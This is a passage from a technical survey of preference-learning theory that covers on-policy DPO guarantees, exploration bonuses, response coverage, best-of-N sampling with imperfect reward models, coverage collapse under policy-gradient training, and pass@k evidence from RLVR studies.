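| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

An offline learner's coefficient stays at 22,026, so by the same formula it would need about 21,000 batches of this size to match three rounds of on-policy DPO. In general, if the weight vector has length at most $B$, on-policy DPO reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons of order

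$$\max\Big\{\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(B)\log\frac B\varepsilon\Big\},$$

up to logarithms and with the reward range fixed, while offline learning can require $C(B)/\varepsilon^2$. The first batch must still be large enough to overcome the reference policy's poor coverage. If good responses are so rare that it contains none, the process never gets started.

The constant $a$ includes $e^{4\beta B}$, where $\beta B$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. This factor is about 55 when $\beta B = 1$ and about 490 million when $\beta B = 5$. The constant also includes $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under the optimal policy. The guarantee is therefore weak if the optimal policy nearly always gives the same response, as it may when $\beta$ is small.

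The guarantee for the paper's hybrid sampler doesn't depend on the initial coverage or $\lambda$. The sampler draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction. Two rounds of about $dB^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough when the reward range is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is small. Constructing that distribution requires a calculation for every prompt over all its possible responses, which is impractical for text.

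A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO, but it peaked early and then declined when trained for five passes over the first batch. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over one batch raised it to 41.3%. In each experiment, both methods started with data from the same policy, but the on-policy learner also received several times as many labelled pairs, so the results do not separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data.

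### Experiments with exploration bonuses

Two papers each tested exploration bonuses on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models over three rounds of training. A preference or reward model supplied the labels. The table gives the final results, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2.0, Chen and colleagues | Win rate on held-out prompts, Chen and colleagues |
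|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 27.3% | 36.1% | 72.4% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 38.2% | 73.0% |
| SE-POPO | not tested | 40.1% | 73.3% |

The differences favour exploration but are small. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is more than XPO gained in either paper. On the held-out prompts, where the same model judged the responses in training and testing, SE-POPO gained less than one point over iterative DPO.

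The bonuses also made responses about 4% longer on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the practical form of the bonus, which lowers the probability of the sampler's responses and so favours long ones. The theoretical version of SE-POPO has a second term that should counteract this, but it requires sampling during each update, which made it too slow to test.

Neither experiment tests the situation where the theory predicts a large gain. Iterative DPO improved substantially in both, so the starting models already produced enough good responses to learn from. A direct test would use prompts for which the starting model almost never gives the best responses, and measure how many labels each method needs to find them.

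## How well do real language models cover good responses?

The guarantees for fine-tuning assume that the reference policy gives good responses a reasonable probability. The largest probability ratio is little help in checking this, because ratios multiply over the tokens of a response. If each of 500 tokens is 10% more probable, the ratio is about $5\times10^{20}$. Newer measures avoid such large numbers by adding up the probabilities of all the good responses, or by measuring how often the ratio is large.

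### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

A good answer usually has many possible wordings, each of them improbable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, therefore measure how often a policy gives any optimal response. Let $\mathcal Y^*_x$ be the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. The response coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

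$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right].$$

For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so smaller is better.

Response coverage is a special case of the average ratio $\bar C^\pi$ in the guarantee for χPO. It equals the average ratio of the comparison policy that samples from the reference policy and keeps only optimal responses, because that policy's ratio to the reference policy is $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)$ for every response it gives. Suppose the correct answer has a million wordings, each with a probability of one in ten million. A policy that always uses one particular wording has a ratio of ten million, but the response coverage is only 10 because the wordings have a total probability of one in ten.

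Response coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works. This method draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. If it uses the true reward, it fails only when none of the $N$ responses is optimal. For a prompt on which an optimal response has probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$(1-p)^N\le e^{-Np}\le\frac1{Np}.$$

The failure rate, averaged over prompts, is at most $\mathcal C/N$, where $\mathcal C$ is the response coverage of the reference policy. With $\mathcal C=50$ and $N=500$, this bound is 10%.

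The actual failure rate is lower and depends on how difficulty varies across prompts. If $p$ is 1/50 for every prompt, 500 samples fail 0.004% of the time. If $p$ is 1/500 for a tenth of the prompts and 1 for the rest, response coverage is still about 50, but the failure rate is 3.7%.

### When more samples hurt

With a learned reward model, each extra sample also adds a chance of picking an overrated response. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.01. The reward model can still give the top score to a worthless response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples. If no other response scores as high, best-of-10 returns the worthless response 0.1% of the time, and best-of-30,000 returns it 95% of the time.

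*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, at any scale, there are problems on which best-of-N with a reward model of error $\varepsilon$ loses at least $0.95\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/32}$ relative to the best policy. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is 0.005 for 10 samples and 0.053 for 1,000.

An upper bound shows the trade-off. Best-of-N gives no response more than $N$ times its reference probability, so its average reward error is at most $\sqrt N\varepsilon$. Adding the chance of missing every optimal response, and the error on the optimal responses themselves, bounds the loss by

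$$\frac{\mathcal C}{N}+\big(\sqrt N+\sqrt{\mathcal C}\big)\,\varepsilon .$$

With $\mathcal C=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.52 at 100 samples, 0.08 at 2,000 and 0.32 at 100,000.

Pessimism can prevent this at inference as well as in training. Instead of returning the top-scoring sample, the learner can draw from the policy that maximises the estimated reward minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is

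$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To do this, it samples from the reference policy and accepts each response with a probability proportional to the last factor. By the argument used for χPO, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon$ with the best $\beta$, or 0.014 in the same example. Extra samples now make the approximation to this policy more accurate and do not add to the reward error. But the learner may need about 7,000 samples per prompt, and the best $\beta$ again depends on the unknown coverage.

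### The coverage profile

Whether a reference policy covers good responses depends largely on its earlier training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse that training with the coverage profile. For a model $\hat\pi$ and a target distribution $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

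the share of the target's responses that the model gives at most $1/N$ times as often as the target does.

The earlier policy answers A 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, with ratios to the reference policy of about 2 for A and 10 for D. Its coverage profile at $N=5$ is 1%. If the reference policy gave D only once in a billion samples, the largest ratio would be ten million, but the coverage profile at $N=5$ would still be 1%.

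A good coverage profile is sufficient and necessary for best-of-N to succeed with a true reward between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most 1/2, then $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples keep the loss relative to the target policy to at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. With $M=50$, a profile of 5% and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 461 samples give a loss of at most 6%. To see why good coverage is necessary, suppose the reward is 1 for responses with a ratio of at least $2N$ and 0 otherwise. The chance that $N$ samples from the model include a rewarded response is at most half the target's chance of giving one, so best-of-N loses at least $\frac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$.

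### What next-token training does for coverage

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text, by maximising its likelihood. Developers track progress by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the text. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence from the data distribution $\pi_D$ to the model, and a small divergence does imply good coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log N-1+1/N}.$$

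However, the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10, and $N$ must reach about $7\times10^{43}$ before the bound falls to 10%.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on coverage that doesn't go through the divergence. Suppose the model class contains the data distribution, and let $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ be the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\alpha$ in log-probability. With $n$ training examples, the maximum likelihood model satisfies, up to constants and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

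$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac1{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\alpha)}{n}+\alpha\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on the response length. For token-level softmax models with $d$ fixed features, it is of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length.

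The proof compares the likelihood of the fitted model with that of the true distribution. Each training example to which the model gives less than $1/N$ of its true probability lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\log N$ relative to the true distribution. A tail bound limits the model's average gain on the other examples to the quantity in braces. Since the fitted model has at least as high a likelihood as the true distribution, the share of badly covered examples is at most that quantity divided by $\log N$. The second term in the theorem accounts for the difference between the training examples and new ones.

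The KL divergence can be infinite even when the coverage profile is small. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and one has a true probability of 1/1,000. That response is missing from 500 training examples 61% of the time. When it is missing, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.1%.

Cross-entropy can also improve while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. The recorded path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell which rule applied. The table simplifies this to a model that divides its probability between the two candidate paths.

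| Probability of each path | KL divergence | Coverage profile at N = 5 | Correct in 1 attempt | Correct in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

Training lowers the divergence, so it moves the model from the first row towards the second. In the experiment, the divergence fell throughout training, while the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest divergence therefore gave worse best-of-N results than a tournament that compared checkpoints on coverage. For each pair of checkpoints, the tournament counts the validation responses to which the second assigns at least $N$ times as much probability as the first. Each checkpoint is scored by its highest count against any other, and the checkpoint with the lowest score is selected.

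A second experiment used paths through 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the coverage profile did not. These are small models on an artificial task. The theorem also assumes exact maximum likelihood, and Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can make coverage worsen with length.

Training text also has to contain good responses for the model to cover them. If a tenth of the responses in the data are good, a model that fails to cover 0.5% of all the responses can fail to cover up to 5% of the good ones.

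### Coverage can collapse during training

Best-of-N always samples from the reference policy, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this policy can lose coverage of the optimal response even while its average reward rises. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, on one prompt with the following responses, where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss.

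| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Each step changes a response's logit in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The second-best response starts twice as likely as the best one, so its logit rises faster. Each worthless response has little probability, so its logit falls slowly, and the second-best response has a long time to pull ahead. By the time the second-best response has most of the probability, the average reward is close to $1-3\varepsilon$ and the best response is rare and barely better than average, so there is almost no gradient to make it more likely again.

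Response coverage starts at 6, so best-of-30 sampling from the initial policy would miss the best response only 0.4% of the time. During training, coverage at some point reaches at least $\frac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this lower bound is 10 billion, and reaching the target and staying there takes at least 57 billion steps at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. The theorem holds with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither noise nor shared weights cause the failure. At a moderate accuracy of $\varepsilon=0.01$, however, the lower bound is only 1.7, which is below the starting value, so coverage may not deteriorate at all.

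A KL penalty towards the starting policy does not prevent coverage from collapsing. The loss can get as small as $\varepsilon$ only if the coefficient $\beta$ is at most about $2.2\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the collapse.

### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse is to use a strong penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If the learner solves each regularised problem exactly, then after $t$ rounds

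$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\frac{\beta\log\mathcal C_{\pi_0}}{t},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The probability of an optimal response never falls. With $\mathcal C_{\pi_0}=6$ and $\beta=1$, 180 rounds bring the loss below 0.01.

Approximate solutions also work if they are accurate enough. If the KL divergence between the new policy and the exact solution is at most $1/(64\,\mathcal C_{\pi_0}T^2\log(eT))$ in each of $T$ rounds, the loss is at most $\beta\log(2\mathcal C_{\pi_0})/T$. On most prompts, every policy also keeps at least half the original probability of producing an optimal response. In the same example, this requires 249 rounds and a tolerance of about $6\times10^{-9}$. That is far stricter than common practice, where developers take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

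For softmax-linear policies whose features can also express the reward, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need on the order of $\mathcal C_{\pi_0}B^3/\varepsilon^3$ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the reward. In a simulation with exact gradients and a larger gap between the two best responses, REINFORCE with a fixed reference reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

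Huang, Jiang and colleagues warn that online DPO is prone to the same collapse because it keeps the original reference policy. But their lower bound applies only to REINFORCE. In the analysis of on-policy DPO for softmax-linear policies, coverage improves from round to round with a fixed reference, provided the learner minimises each loss exactly.

Resets solve an optimisation problem but do not correct errors in the reward. After $t$ exact rounds, the policy solves the original regularised problem with the penalty reduced to $\beta/t$. If the reward comes from a model fitted to comparisons, repeated resets therefore gradually remove the KL penalty's intended protection against that model's errors.

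### Does post-training narrow coverage in practice?

Researchers usually measure coverage by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Most recent studies concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Researchers often find that pass@1 rises while pass@k falls for large $k$, as in the graph example above. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this "pass@k inversion" and argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights solutions the model can already sample.

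In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a task the starting models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On a set of programming problems, Qwen's coverage moved in opposite directions depending on whether it was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus code.

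Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's solution strategies before and after training, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

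A small net change can hide larger movements in both directions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after GRPO, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Test | Solved only before training | Solved only after training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| AMC23 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| AIME24 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| AIME25 | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME26 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Average | 6.3% | 5.4% |

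Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and the averages do not establish a net loss.

The difficulty of the training problems explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that updating only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's, while updating on problems with more successes could lower it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, likewise found that training on hard problems most expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but that long training on them made it lose the ability to solve easier ones. Coverage would then tend to grow on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little ability to lose, and shrink on familiar ones.

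Supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can reduce coverage. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recorded solutions to GSM8K problems, half in ordinary language and half in code. When each problem came with both kinds of solution, pass@k at large $k$ fell only slightly during training. When each problem came with just one kind, pass@k rose and then fell sharply, even though the overall mix was the same. Forcing more variety in the first tokens of a response reversed part of the drop, so the model could still produce some of the solutions it had stopped giving.

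Pass@k has limits as a measure of coverage. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that lucky guesses can raise the score when the number of attempts is large, and that finite sampling cannot distinguish a zero probability from a tiny one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a pass@1024 of 64%. If a model had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a solution on each attempt, 1,024 attempts would find it only 1% of the time.

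The best-of-N bound turns pass@k into a lower bound on response coverage. On BoxNet before training, the model failed on 66% of problems after 1,024 attempts at each, so $\mathcal C$ is at least $0.66\times1{,}024$, or about 680. No number of attempts gives an upper bound, because a few unsolved problems could make $\mathcal C$ arbitrarily large.

Rare solutions also limit what training can achieve. In Qu's experiments with small models and artificial tasks, some models could carry out each step of a solution separately but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

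### What carries over to human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, not from human preferences. The best-of-N bound, the coverage profile and the collapse theorem apply to any bounded reward, including a learned one, although "optimal" then means optimal according to the reward model. The measured percentages do not transfer to tasks such as summarising a post, which has no single correct answer, so response coverage depends heavily on how good a summary has to be to count. If 1% of a model's summaries are the very best and another 30% are almost as good, its response coverage is 100 when only the very best count and about 3 when both groups do.

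Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker that can pick out one correct answer among 1,024. When answers are judged by human preferences, a reward model has to choose the answer, and the possible loss from its errors grows with the number of samples. A model that often produces an excellent summary somewhere among 1,024 attempts may therefore be no more useful than one that produces a good summary within ten attempts.

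Narrowing would matter for preference learning if the fine-tuned policy generated the responses for the next round of comparisons, because labellers cannot judge responses that the policy no longer produces. The RLVR studies show that such narrowing can happen, but they do not establish how much to expect from preference training, where the reward is graded and several quite different responses can score well.
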